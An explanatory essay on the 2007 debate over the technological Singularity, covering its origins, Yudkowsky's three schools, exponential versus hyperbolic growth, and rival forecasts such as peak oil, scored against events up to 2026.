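# The Singularity as a forecast: the futurist debate of 2007 and the evidence for an intelligence explosion

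## What "the Singularity" meant around 2007

Some mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists have used "the technological singularity", or just "the Singularity", to mean a technological change so fast or so deep that it would transform human life. Most versions depend on the creation of minds more intelligent than any human, mainly through artificial intelligence (AI), but they differ in what they predict and why. Around 2007, when the idea had begun to reach a wide audience, people often argued about the Singularity without noticing that they meant different things by it.

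The idea drew public attention in 2006 and 2007. In early 2006, The Futurist ran a feature, *Reinventing humanity*, which opened with the inventor Ray Kurzweil announcing "the most profound and transformative event in the history of humanity", and five other writers responded. In September 2007, about 600 people attended the second annual Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), they discussed whether a machine intelligence of 2030 or 2050 would keep people as pets or turn the whole Earth into "computronium", matter rearranged to do computation.

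### Where the word came from

The usual starting point is *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir, in Ulam's wording, and it does not mention machines smarter than people, a particular curve or a date.

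The idea of such machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the summary of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and added, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

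Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, linked the word to intelligent machines. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his recollection of first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It also quotes his short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which likened the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He was complaining partly as a writer, because a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

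Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, described a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It named four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress, which would bring only a glut of riches, whereas Vinge saw the superhuman mind as the essence of the Singularity.

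Most of the people who had heard the word by 2007 got it through Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future *period* in which technology changes so fast that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expected people to merge with their machines during that period, at the end of a long, smooth acceleration that began with the origin of life. The chapter cites Ulam's sentence as evidence that von Neumann saw progress as exponential, but the sentence describes only accelerating progress, which need not be exponential.

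### Three schools

By 2007, "the Singularity" could mean a trend, a limit on foresight or a chain reaction. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished these meanings that September in a blog post for his employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which organised the Summit. He identified three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

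The core claim of the *accelerating change* school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, is that technology feeds on itself and so accelerates, which means people are wrong to expect the next few decades to bring only roughly as much change as the last few did. The strong claim is that this acceleration also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

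Vinge's school is called the *event horizon*, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past and be much stranger than most science fiction. The strong version holds that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do, which makes the future after smarter-than-human intelligence absolutely unpredictable. For example, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know where it would move next.

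This strong claim seems to me to go further than its own example supports. A spectator who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still bet sensibly on it to win. Vinge's essay is also milder. It speculates at some length about life after the Singularity, mainly by analogy with how humans treat animals.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the third school, the *intelligence explosion*. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds build better ways of making minds smarter. For the strong claim, Yudkowsky compared this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about nine more before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process tends to grow until something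 outside stops it. Yudkowsky claimed that it would pass the human level and reach superintelligence before it met any physical limit, at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

The core claims of the three schools are compatible. Technology can speed up over the centuries, reach the point of improving on the brain, and then enter a loop that makes the future very strange. But the strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors that manufacturers fit on a chip. Suppose a forecaster extends that curve to 2099, and smarter-than-human AI arrives before then. The forecaster is claiming to know what those minds will achieve, which the strong event horizon claim rules out, and assuming that they will improve chips at the same pace as human engineers did, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim. The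 event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also contradict each other, because the prediction that AI will climb rapidly to superintelligence is about what happens after smarter minds exist.

Kurzweil had an answer of sorts. The first chapter of the book describes a feedback cycle much like Good's, in which machines redesign themselves faster than unaided humans can follow. Kurzweil used it to explain how the trend could continue once progress became too quick for human brains, with smarter minds sustaining the curve instead of breaking it. This is coherent, but it assumes that the trend would hold after machines took over. Human engineers produced all the data up to that point, so the data cannot show that machines would work at exactly the pace the old trend requires. In the Kurzweil Library's chapter, Kurzweil finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the event horizon.

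The labels fit the claims better than they fit the people, because Vinge wrote about a runaway as well as unpredictability, and Kurzweil borrowed from the other schools. Still, Yudkowsky insisted that a school needs premises and a conclusion. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a technological-optimist movement, had defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that nothing follows from this definition, which picks out a date on a graph without giving a reason to care about it.

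Later writers have mostly settled on the third school. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers noted a loose sense of the word (ever faster change with unpredictable results) and a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity), but used it for Good's explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, the term still has "a number of different meanings", but on the site it mainly refers to the intelligence explosion.

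### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the disagreement over whether to expect a smooth trend or an explosion is about the shape of a curve. A quantity grows *exponentially* when its doubling time stays the same. Something that doubles every 10 years is four times its starting size after 20 years and about a thousand times after 100. It becomes enormous, but its size is finite at every date.

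If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the growth is *hyperbolic*. When the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5, and the next 2.5, the intervals never total more than 20 years, so the quantity passes every finite size before year 20.

| Years elapsed | Doubling every 10 years | Each doubling takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
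| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

Exponential growth obeys dx/dt = kx, so the percentage growth rate is constant. The hyperbolic example obeys dx/dt = kx², so the percentage rate rises in proportion to x. If x starts at 1 and k is 1/20, with t in years, the solution is x = 20/(20 − t). At t = 20 the formula divides by zero, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The quantity reaches a thousand times its starting size about a week before that date, while exponential growth with the same k takes more than a century to do so.

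Kurzweil used this kind of curve, y = 1/x, to explain the word, and then wrote that technology's growth rates would "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". Even the "double exponential" growth he claimed for computing, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, does not reach infinity at any date. An exponential curve also has no natural turning point. The "knee of the curve", beyond which Kurzweil wrote that growth turns explosive, depends on the graph's vertical scale. Stretching the vertical axis moves the knee to an earlier year.

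A feedback loop in which better AI raises research output, which in turn produces better AI, can turn the first kind of growth into the second. Chalmers calls the simplest case a "speed explosion" and traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles for every two years of work by chip designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those chips. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take a total of four years.

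This result depends on each doubling needing the same amount of work. If each needs twice as much as the last, the faster designers just keep up, every doubling takes two calendar years, and growth is exponential. If each needs more than twice as much, progress slows despite the feedback loop.

No position in this debate requires a literal infinity. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would stop the series, and in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), an essay that circulated in draft in 2007, Nick Bostrom took "singularity" to suggest only extreme abruptness. An observer can usefully check whether each doubling takes less time than the last, and how long that continues.

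### Machines, minds and uploads

*Human-level AI* is a machine that can do most mental work about as well as people. *Superintelligence* is a mind far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work, which for Bostrom includes strategy, science and invention. Chalmers distinguished three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He conceded that this scale assumes intelligence exists and can be compared across very different systems. Deep Blue, which was superhuman at chess and could do nothing else, has no obvious place on it. For his argument, Chalmers judged intelligence wholly by behaviour, which leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious.

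A mind might also be superhuman merely by being fast. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the interesting kind, because it is not clear that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. A mind with "strong" superhumanity would think in ways that no human does at any speed.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Writers of the 2000s often pictured one program rewriting its own source code. The term also covers a large number of AI systems each doing ordinary laboratory research, which creates the same feedback loop.

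*Whole brain emulation*, or uploading, would reach human-level AI without anyone working out how to design a mind. In Bostrom's description, microscopes scan a preserved brain slice by slice, software reconstructs its network of neurons from the images and adds a working model of each type of neuron, and a powerful computer runs the result. Better scans and bigger computers can make up for a poorer understanding of the brain. If this worked, the upload could be copied with its skills in minutes or hours, so the supply of expert labour could grow as fast as the supply of computers. Bostrom therefore thought an intelligence explosion was realistic if uploading is feasible, even without a new and better kind of mind.

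### Four claims in one word

The AI-driven Singularity of 2007 consisted of four claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

1. *Human-level AI arrives.* Kurzweil, Vinge and Good all expected it. A person can accept this and think that the machines will be too expensive, or too few, to matter much to research.
2. *It speeds up AI research.* A machine that does most mental work as well as people might still leave researchers waiting for experiments to finish or for new chips.
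3. *The speed-up sustains itself.* Each round of better AI has to bring on the next at least as quickly, even though the remaining improvements may be harder to find. A large, one-off acceleration would satisfy the second claim and fail this one.
4. *The result transforms the world abruptly and by a stated date.* This is the claim that made headlines, and it is really a pair. Bostrom observed that believers in a sudden transition usually also believe it is a few decades away, although the two beliefs are "quite distinct".

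The schools depend on different items in this list. A strong intelligence explosion requires the first three but not a date. The event horizon requires only smarter-than-human minds of any origin, including improved human brains, and does not require a self-sustaining loop. The strong form of accelerating change depends on dates, because precise prediction is all it adds to the core claim.

Chalmers's version shows that one can argue for an intelligence explosion with almost no timetable. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but would have been surprised to see it within three decades. His argument allowed "centuries" for human-level AI to arrive and "decades" for each of the two steps from there to superintelligence.

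## The rival scenarios and how they have fared

Several of the scenarios that rivalled the Singularity around 2007 had much more definite timetables than Chalmers's, and one geologist had even named the day world oil production would peak. Other writers expected ordinary globalisation to continue, feared a nuclear war, or suspected that software would never be good enough for a Singularity. Nearly twenty years later, some of these scenarios can be checked against events.

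Most of this work was scenario writing, in which an author describes how a future might come about without claiming that it will. Scenarios provide limited evidence. Working out what drives the change, what happens first and how people react often exposes contradictions, so a scenario that survives is at least coherent. A good one also describes early signs that readers can watch for. But writing a scenario doesn't establish how likely it is, and the details that make it convincing also make it less likely, because all of them have to come true. A scenario with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has about a one in three chance of happening as described.

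Vinge (2005) defended scenario planning in a talk to the computing association USENIX. He warned against relying on "a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated" or a "single grand projection". He said planners should work out several credible futures and watch for signs of each, which should make them more flexible than people who had planned for only one. He also admitted that this approach "does not cover the space of all surprises".

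### Oil depletion, the flat world and the Singularity

In January 2008, Thomas Franke, the chief information officer of the University of New Hampshire, compared three futures for university administrators in *How Technology Will Shape Our Future* (Franke, 2008), a bulletin for the higher-education computing association EDUCAUSE. For each, he asked what drives change, on what timeline, with what result, and what could derail it. He considered only scenarios that appealed to evidence and reason and gave technology a key role, which excluded religious prophecy. He declined to pick one and called choosing among them a gamble.

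Richard Heinberg, a teacher at New College of California and the most prominent writer on *peak oil*, the point at which world oil production peaks and starts to fall, described the gloomiest future. His argument was based on the energy return on energy invested, the ratio of the energy a fuel supplies to the energy people spend getting it. At a ratio of 20, producers use 5% of the energy they extract and society keeps 95%, while at a ratio of 2, society keeps only half. Heinberg thought the very high returns on fossil fuels had made complex industrial societies possible, and that these societies would become less complex as the fuels ran down. In his scenario, large nations "may eventually devolve into regional enclaves", and by the next century survivors would tell their grandchildren about people who flew in metal birds.

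James Howard Kunstler's *The Long Emergency* describes a similar collapse. Other peak-oil writers, including the Princeton geologist Kenneth Deffeyes, expected something milder. Franke noticed that these writers never presented this as a disagreement, perhaps because they all wanted to alert people to the problem. He also found a plain mistake in Heinberg's argument. Heinberg conceded that computers hardly depend on oil directly, but expected the electrical grid to fail and nearly all digital records to become irretrievable. Data on a disk survives a power failure, and Franke saw no good reason to think that electricity would be gone forever.

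Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, had the least ambitious scenario and by far the most readers. In *The World Is Flat* (2005), he argued that communications technology had allowed the stages of production to be carried out anywhere, so individuals could compete and collaborate worldwide. He dated this era from 2000, after eras of powerful nation states and then multinational companies. Friedman relied mainly on interviews and anecdotes, and a reviewer quoted by Franke called the book "culturally misinformed".

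In Kurzweil's scenario, technology continues biological evolution. Franke highlighted Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century would bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the current rate, and that nanotechnology would abolish scarcity. Franke sorted the critics into those who think human knowledge has inherent limits and those who think Kurzweil underestimated the work involved. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist in the second group, expected complexity to limit software however fast the hardware became.

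| | Heinberg's oil depletion | Friedman's flat world | Kurzweil's Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Energy, and the social complexity that cheap energy supports | Economic competition and communications technology | Information technology, as a continuation of evolution |
| Dates | World oil peak between 2006 and 2016 | Under way since 2000, with no end date | People merge with machines by about 2050 |
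| Outcome | Industrial civilisation breaks up | Ever more global competition and collaboration | Abundance, then a machine-based civilisation that spreads into space |
| Weak point | Assumes that substitutes come too late and the grid never recovers | Thin evidence, and an exception for any "geopolitical explosion" | Software may be much harder to improve than hardware |

The three scenarios are less opposed than they look in the table. Friedman also expected "a serious energy shortage" at best, and a struggle over resources at worst. Heinberg and Kurzweil both saw history as a rise in complexity, but disagreed about whether it could be sustained.

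### Bostrom's four families

Franke chose three futures he found compelling. Bostrom was more systematic and sorted humanity's long-term prospects into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He used *posthumanity* to mean technological or economic development so advanced that it radically changes the human condition, whether or not anyone alters human biology.

The few scholars who had estimated the probability of human *extinction* gave alarming figures. The philosopher John Leslie estimated a 30% chance that humanity would fail to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees put its chance of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than even. Bostrom warned that these figures might suffer from publication bias, since people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. He was still worried, mainly about new technologies.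 Humans have survived volcanoes and asteroids for tens of thousands of years, but have no such record with engineered viruses or superintelligent machines. Extinction is only partly a rival to the Singularity, because a superintelligence could cause it.

*Recurrent collapse* means that civilisation falls, recovers and falls again, without end. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies collapse because they solve their supply problems by adding bureaucracy, armies and colonies until the extra complexity is no longer worthwhile. But all the historical collapses were local, and other advanced societies carried on. Bostrom did not expect climate change to cause a global collapse. The British government's Stern Review had estimated its harm as equivalent to a permanent loss of 5 to 20% of consumption per person, while world output per person had grown by about 860% over the twentieth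 century.

A worldwide collapse could happen, but an endless series of them would need an unusual cause. It would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that know what destroyed the last one, without ever killing everybody. Each cycle also gives the pattern another chance to end. If that chance is 5% per cycle, through either extinction or a breakthrough to posthumanity, the probability that the pattern lasts for 50 cycles is 0.95^50, or about 8%, and it keeps falling towards zero. The pattern could continue forever only if the chance of it ending shrank fast enough from one cycle to the next.

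A *plateau* could begin now or later. Bostrom found the first version implausible because it requires a sudden break with long-established trends. If the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost fifty times larger by 2100. The second version, in which technology climbs for a while and then stops for good, needs something to stop it. Bostrom considered three candidates:

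- **Physical law.** He saw no fundamental law that would prevent a posthuman condition.
- **Difficulty.** A long sequence of feasible steps only causes delay. A permanent barrier would need systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. Such a barrier would also have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike.
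- **Refusal.** Every country would have to give up further development and stick to that decision for tens of thousands of years. The means of enforcing it, such as mind control or total surveillance, might change human life enough to count as posthuman.

He conceded that a plateau could outlast a cycle of collapses, since a stable enough regime might prevent any further change. Vinge's USENIX talk had included such a future, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", which assumed only a few more years of hardware improvements and some malignant advances in software.

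Bostrom's reasoning is persuasive over ten thousand years but much weaker over fifty. When he dismissed technical difficulty, he said he was not concerned with timescales. If building a thinking machine takes three centuries of feasible steps, posthumanity would still arrive eventually, but every forecast of a Singularity this century would be wrong. Posthumanity could also come through slow progress without an intelligence explosion, so even a reader who accepts all of his arguments against collapse and plateau has no particular reason to expect an abrupt transition.

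### Vinge's futures without a Singularity

The more immediate threat to the forecast was a plateau lasting a few generations, and Vinge himself described one in detail. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) was a talk he gave that February to a San Francisco seminar series on long-term thinking. He held that events after a Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", which left him little to say about the next ten thousand years, so he asked what would follow if the Singularity never came.

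He explained its absence by saying that people never figure out how to "do the software". Two years earlier he had called the same idea "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law": the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. Each doubling of hardware power would raise that maximum by the same amount, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do. Ten doublings, for example, would make a machine about a thousand times as powerful but improve its software by only ten equal steps.

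Vinge called the resulting period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and listed its possible symptoms, which form a rough causal chain:

1. Creating software remains a matter of software engineering.
2. Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, some so completely that no amount of money can hide it.
3. Attempts at total automation end in disaster. A human air traffic controller occasionally steers one aircraft into another, while a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point.
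4. Demand for advanced hardware falls because nobody can use it properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails without reaching a physical barrier.
5. Materials research stagnates, partly for lack of new computers.
6. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving the longest. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases, but no software that can properly exploit them.
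7. AI does not fulfil its promise, and neither do technologies that needed something like it, such as general-purpose molecular assemblers. Most people are not surprised.

Vinge pointed to huge software projects that had already failed at the FBI, at the US tax authority and in air traffic control as examples of the early symptoms, according to the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk. He imagined the nerds of 2040 wandering around their old-folks' homes, asking where the Singularity was.

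Three longer-term scenarios follow from there. In *A Return to MADness*, environmental stress pushes nations back into the nuclear stand-off of mutually assured destruction, and one "bad afternoon" ends civilisation. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world escaped this between 1970 and 1990. In *The Golden Age*, education and the internet bring out the best in people, population declines peacefully to about three billion, and everyone has a high standard of living. *The Wheel of Time* is a cycle of disasters and recoveries, with archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" as its heroes. Vinge found it much more plausible than *The Golden Age*, but admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles". Because a species confined to one planet has only one chance, he proposed self-sufficient settlements in space as the remedy.

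In his notes, Vinge maintained that he still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". Someone could make this claim while giving catastrophe a 60% chance, the Singularity 25% and everything else 15%. The foundation's summary omits "non-catastrophic" and has him calling a Singularity within a few decades the most likely outcome. In another talk, Vinge (2005) had described it as "not at all a sure thing".

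### Oil production against the predicted peaks

Peak oil is the easiest rival scenario to judge because its advocates gave dates. The geologist M. King Hubbert had correctly predicted that American oil production would peak between 1966 and 1972, and Deffeyes applied Hubbert's methods to the world. In *Join us as we watch the crisis unfolding* (2006), Deffeyes announced that the peak had passed on December 16, 2005. He had previously predicted Thanksgiving Day of that year, and wrote that the forecast had been "in error by three weeks". A hostile blog post, Peak Oil Debunked's *279. THE MANY WRONG PREDICTIONS OF KEN DEFFEYES* (2006), quotes an even earlier statement that he was 99% confident the peak would come in 2004.

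The error was much larger than three weeks. World production of crude oil and condensate, a light liquid that comes up with natural gas, reached a record 86.7 million barrels a day in February 2026, according to US government data charted in *Record High February World Oil Production* (Ovi, 2026). That record rules out a peak in 2005 or 2006, or at any time in Heinberg's range of 2006 to 2016.

Production then fell sharply when war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Oil Market Report* (2026) put total oil supply in April at 95.1 million barrels a day, down 12.8 million since February. (This measure covers more liquids than Ovi's, so its totals are higher.) Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), citing the agency's November figures, reported that supply had recovered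 to 105.4 million by October. That was still 2.9 million below a year earlier, but geology did not cause the fall, since depleted fields do not recover by millions of barrels a day within a few months.

The war does provide a crude test of another part of Heinberg's scenario, the fragility of industrial society. The world lost about 12% of its oil supply in two months. A leading benchmark crude reached $144 a barrel, airlines and chemical plants cut back, and governments and companies drew heavily on their oil stocks, but industrial society did not collapse. This is only weak evidence against Heinberg, because stored oil can cover a temporary gap but not a permanent decline.

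The forecasters mainly missed shale. From 2008, shale drilling reversed a decades-long decline in American crude production, and output reached a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). Hubbert's method had underestimated production even before the shale boom. He had drawn the decline as a mirror image of the rise, and IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* notes that American output in 2000 was 2.3 times what this curve indicated. The amount of oil worth extracting depends on prices and technology, which a curve fitted to past production does not include.

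The forecasts' geological claims may partly hold if they are read as covering only conventional oil, since shale is a different and more difficult resource. Their social predictions fail even on that reading, because trucks run just as well on fuel from shale. Heinberg also predicted a decline in energy as a whole. The Post Carbon Institute's *A Synopsis of Richard Heinberg's book* (2004) warned that industrial societies would "increasingly have less energy available" after the peak, even if they switched to alternatives. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) shows that total energy supply rose 1.7% in 2025, to more than 600 exajoules, and that every source grew.

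Heinberg was closer to right in doubting that alternatives could replace fossil fuels quickly. Fossil fuels still provided 86% of the world's energy in 2025, by the Energy Institute's count. Oil lasted longer than he expected. Production must peak at some point because oil is finite, but the predicted dates have proved wrong, and the collapse that was supposed to follow has not happened.

### Globalisation, software and survival

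Friedman is harder to score because he gave neither a number nor a deadline. He assumed that "barring some geopolitical explosion", the world would become more and more globalised. One rough measure is world trade (exports plus imports) as a share of world output, which rose from about 40% in 1990 to about 60% in 2008, by World Bank figures, and has since fluctuated without a lasting rise. Measured by trade, then, the world stayed highly connected but did not keep becoming more so. This measure is not entirely fair to Friedman, whose flat world included online collaboration that barely registers as trade.

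Energy shows the same mixture. According to the Energy Institute's review, India imports 86% of the oil it consumes, Europe 75% and China 73%. But in a foreword to the review, the consultancy KPMG describes a global energy system that is "fragmenting" as governments pursue separate strategies for security. Friedman could fairly invoke his exception for a geopolitical explosion, since a war that closes the Strait of Hormuz looks a lot like one, but an exception that wide would protect his forecast from almost any failure.

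Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams scenario has fared badly. Its first symptom was that creating software would remain purely an engineering trade. That is no longer so, because in 2026 AI systems write, test and rewrite large programs from instructions in ordinary language, usually with engineers supervising. Large software projects still fail, some no doubt spectacularly. But the scenario depended on these failures destroying demand for better hardware, and that demand has grown instead. The Energy Institute lists data centres and AI among the new drivers of electricity demand in 2025. Developers also train AI systems on the enormous databases that the scenario expected nobody to be able to exploit.

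Vinge was partly right, since programmers never worked out how to write a mind line by line. In the USENIX talk he had listed some signs of an approaching Singularity, including neural networks, for which the hardware "may be up to the promise", and programming "as an exercise in training/teaching". That is a good description of how today's AI came about. Molecular assemblers, which he expected to fail along with AI, still do not exist.

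The nuclear war and extinction scenarios are almost impossible to score, because even the pessimists would have expected humanity to survive these nineteen years. If the chance of surviving a century is 50% and the risk is constant, the chance of surviving any nineteen years is about 88%. Also, if humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be around to record it.

### What a rival's failure adds

If the futures on the list excluded one another, discrediting the doomsayers of 2007 would make the Singularity a little more likely, though people sometimes argue as if it vindicated the optimists. Suppose someone in 2007 gave oil-driven collapse a 30% chance, the Singularity 10% and everything else 60%. Ruling out the collapse raises the Singularity to 10 in 70, or about 14%. Most of the freed probability goes to "everything else", which includes decades of unremarkable growth and remains six times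 as likely as the Singularity.

The rival scenarios are not mutually exclusive. Kunstler and others believed that scarce energy would bring back human labour. *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis* (Resilience, 2010) disputes this with the example of a company that replaces its security guard with a robot. The post was written by someone worried about oil, though it already called the case for a very near-term peak "quite weak". The guard drives to work in a pickup truck and may fly somewhere on holiday, while the robot needs a little electricity and no oil. An oil shortage might therefore do nothing to stop automation. If peak oil could have arrived on time without preventing the Singularity, its failure to arrive is not much of an argument for the Singularity.

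The failure of Vinge's scenario matters more, because the scenario was a specific reason to doubt that human-level AI would ever arrive. Software has made use of better hardware, so anyone who rejected the Singularity because they thought it could not has reason to reconsider. But this is mostly evidence for the first of the four claims behind the AI-driven Singularity. Whether the speed-up sustains itself is still an open question, and the answer depends, as Bostrom noted, on whether intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Something like Vinge's logarithmic rule could still apply to AI research, even though it did not keep computers from becoming useful.

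Deffeyes predicted a date by extending a smooth curve, and he was wrong because the curve did not account for shale drilling. Kurzweil uses the same method to get his dates, and the failure of a pessimistic extrapolation gives little reason to trust an optimistic one. Shale drilling did overcome a limit that serious people had treated as fixed. But human engineers achieved that by ordinary means, and continued progress of that kind is one of the scenarios that rival the Singularity.

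## Why some called it a forecast and others speculation

Kurzweil's critics challenged his predictions without waiting to see whether his dates would hold. Between about 2004 and 2009, engineers, novelists, philosophers and AI researchers argued about whether the Singularity was a forecast and why anyone would want to believe in it. They often treated these as one question, but embarrassing reasons for believing a claim don't make it false, and a claim that sounds sober may still be impossible to test.

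### A summit, a magazine and a panel

Believers in the Singularity ran the Singularity Summit of September 2007, but some doubters attended, including Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who expected thinking machines to arrive gradually. He asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected behaviour emerging from its enormous network of servers, and Norvig said it had not. Brooks described the exchange in June 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's special report on the Singularity, which presented the idea to the magazine's audience of professional engineers.

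IEEE Spectrum's editors invited half a dozen outside authors, most of whom had not publicly taken a side, but the magazine itself was less neutral. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette complained that the idea had no substance, and the press release advertised "a scorecard of true believers, atheists, and agnostics". In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked the extrapolation of exponential trends, while the economist Robin Hanson considered how cheap machine labour would affect the economy. Vinge wrote the closing piece. The magazine also collected opinions from well-known technologists and scientists, which together with the essays give a fair picture of the range of views in 2008.

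| Person | Expectation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | By 2030, barring catastrophe | Hardware keeps improving, and fewer and fewer tasks need a human |
| John Casti, who simulated complex systems | Yes, at an uncertain date | The idea is scientifically and philosophically sound |
| Gordon Bell, Microsoft Research | Broadly yes | Supported the notion but could not see the particular steps |
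| Rodney Brooks | A gradual change, with no human-level AI before 2030 | Fundamental breakthroughs are still missing |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Perhaps someday, but not for a couple of centuries | Life and intelligence are far more complex than believers think |
| Gordon Moore, of Moore's law | Not for a long time, if ever | Humans have more than intellect, including skilful hands |
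| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm and Numenta | No runaway, ever | Intelligence needs training, and exponential growth runs out of resources |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | Not the slightest reason to expect it | Being able to imagine a future is no evidence for it |

These answers are hard to combine because people were not all answering the same question. Hawkins meant a runaway process in which machines design better machines. Casti meant the end of human supremacy on Earth, and Bell meant a computer that knows everything people know and solves problems better than they do. Some of the reasons were also weak. Moore, whose law supplied much of the believers' evidence, admitted he did not know why he felt as he did. Pinker correctly noted that jet packs and domed cities never arrived, but his list of failed predictions left out the successful ones.

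The third, quieter venue was a panel on long-term AI futures, commissioned in 2008 by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. After months of discussion by email and telephone, most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

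The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about any large-scale loss of control over AI. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the chairs' interim report gives hardly any of those reasons, and no probability or date. Some panellists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its possible forms, and it is hard to be confident that one is unlikely without first defining it. Still, the verdict deserves some weight because these were leading researchers who knew how slow the work was. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called progress somewhat disappointing.

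### The rapture of the nerds

The objection that most irritated believers was the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod's joke that the Singularity was "the rapture of the nerds", a reference to the belief of some American Protestants that God will soon lift the faithful into heaven. His fellow novelist Cory Doctorow (2007) developed the comparison in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*. He argued that many people, particularly in the Abrahamic faiths, see history as a decline from paradise that must eventually end in an apocalypse. Believers in progress see history as improvement, but that must also stop somewhere, if only because people run out of improvements to imagine. For Doctorow, the Singularity was that stopping point. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, he added that people fill the gaps in their picture of the future with the present.

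Bruce Sterling, another novelist, was equally dismissive in a 2004 talk, calling the Singularity an "end-of-history notion" that was becoming dated, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary. He also objected that believers never defined intelligence, and that leaving the key term undefined makes it easy to "divide by zero" and arrive at infinite speed. This is a better objection than the religious one, and the AAAI panellists who asked for definitions seem to have had a similar worry.

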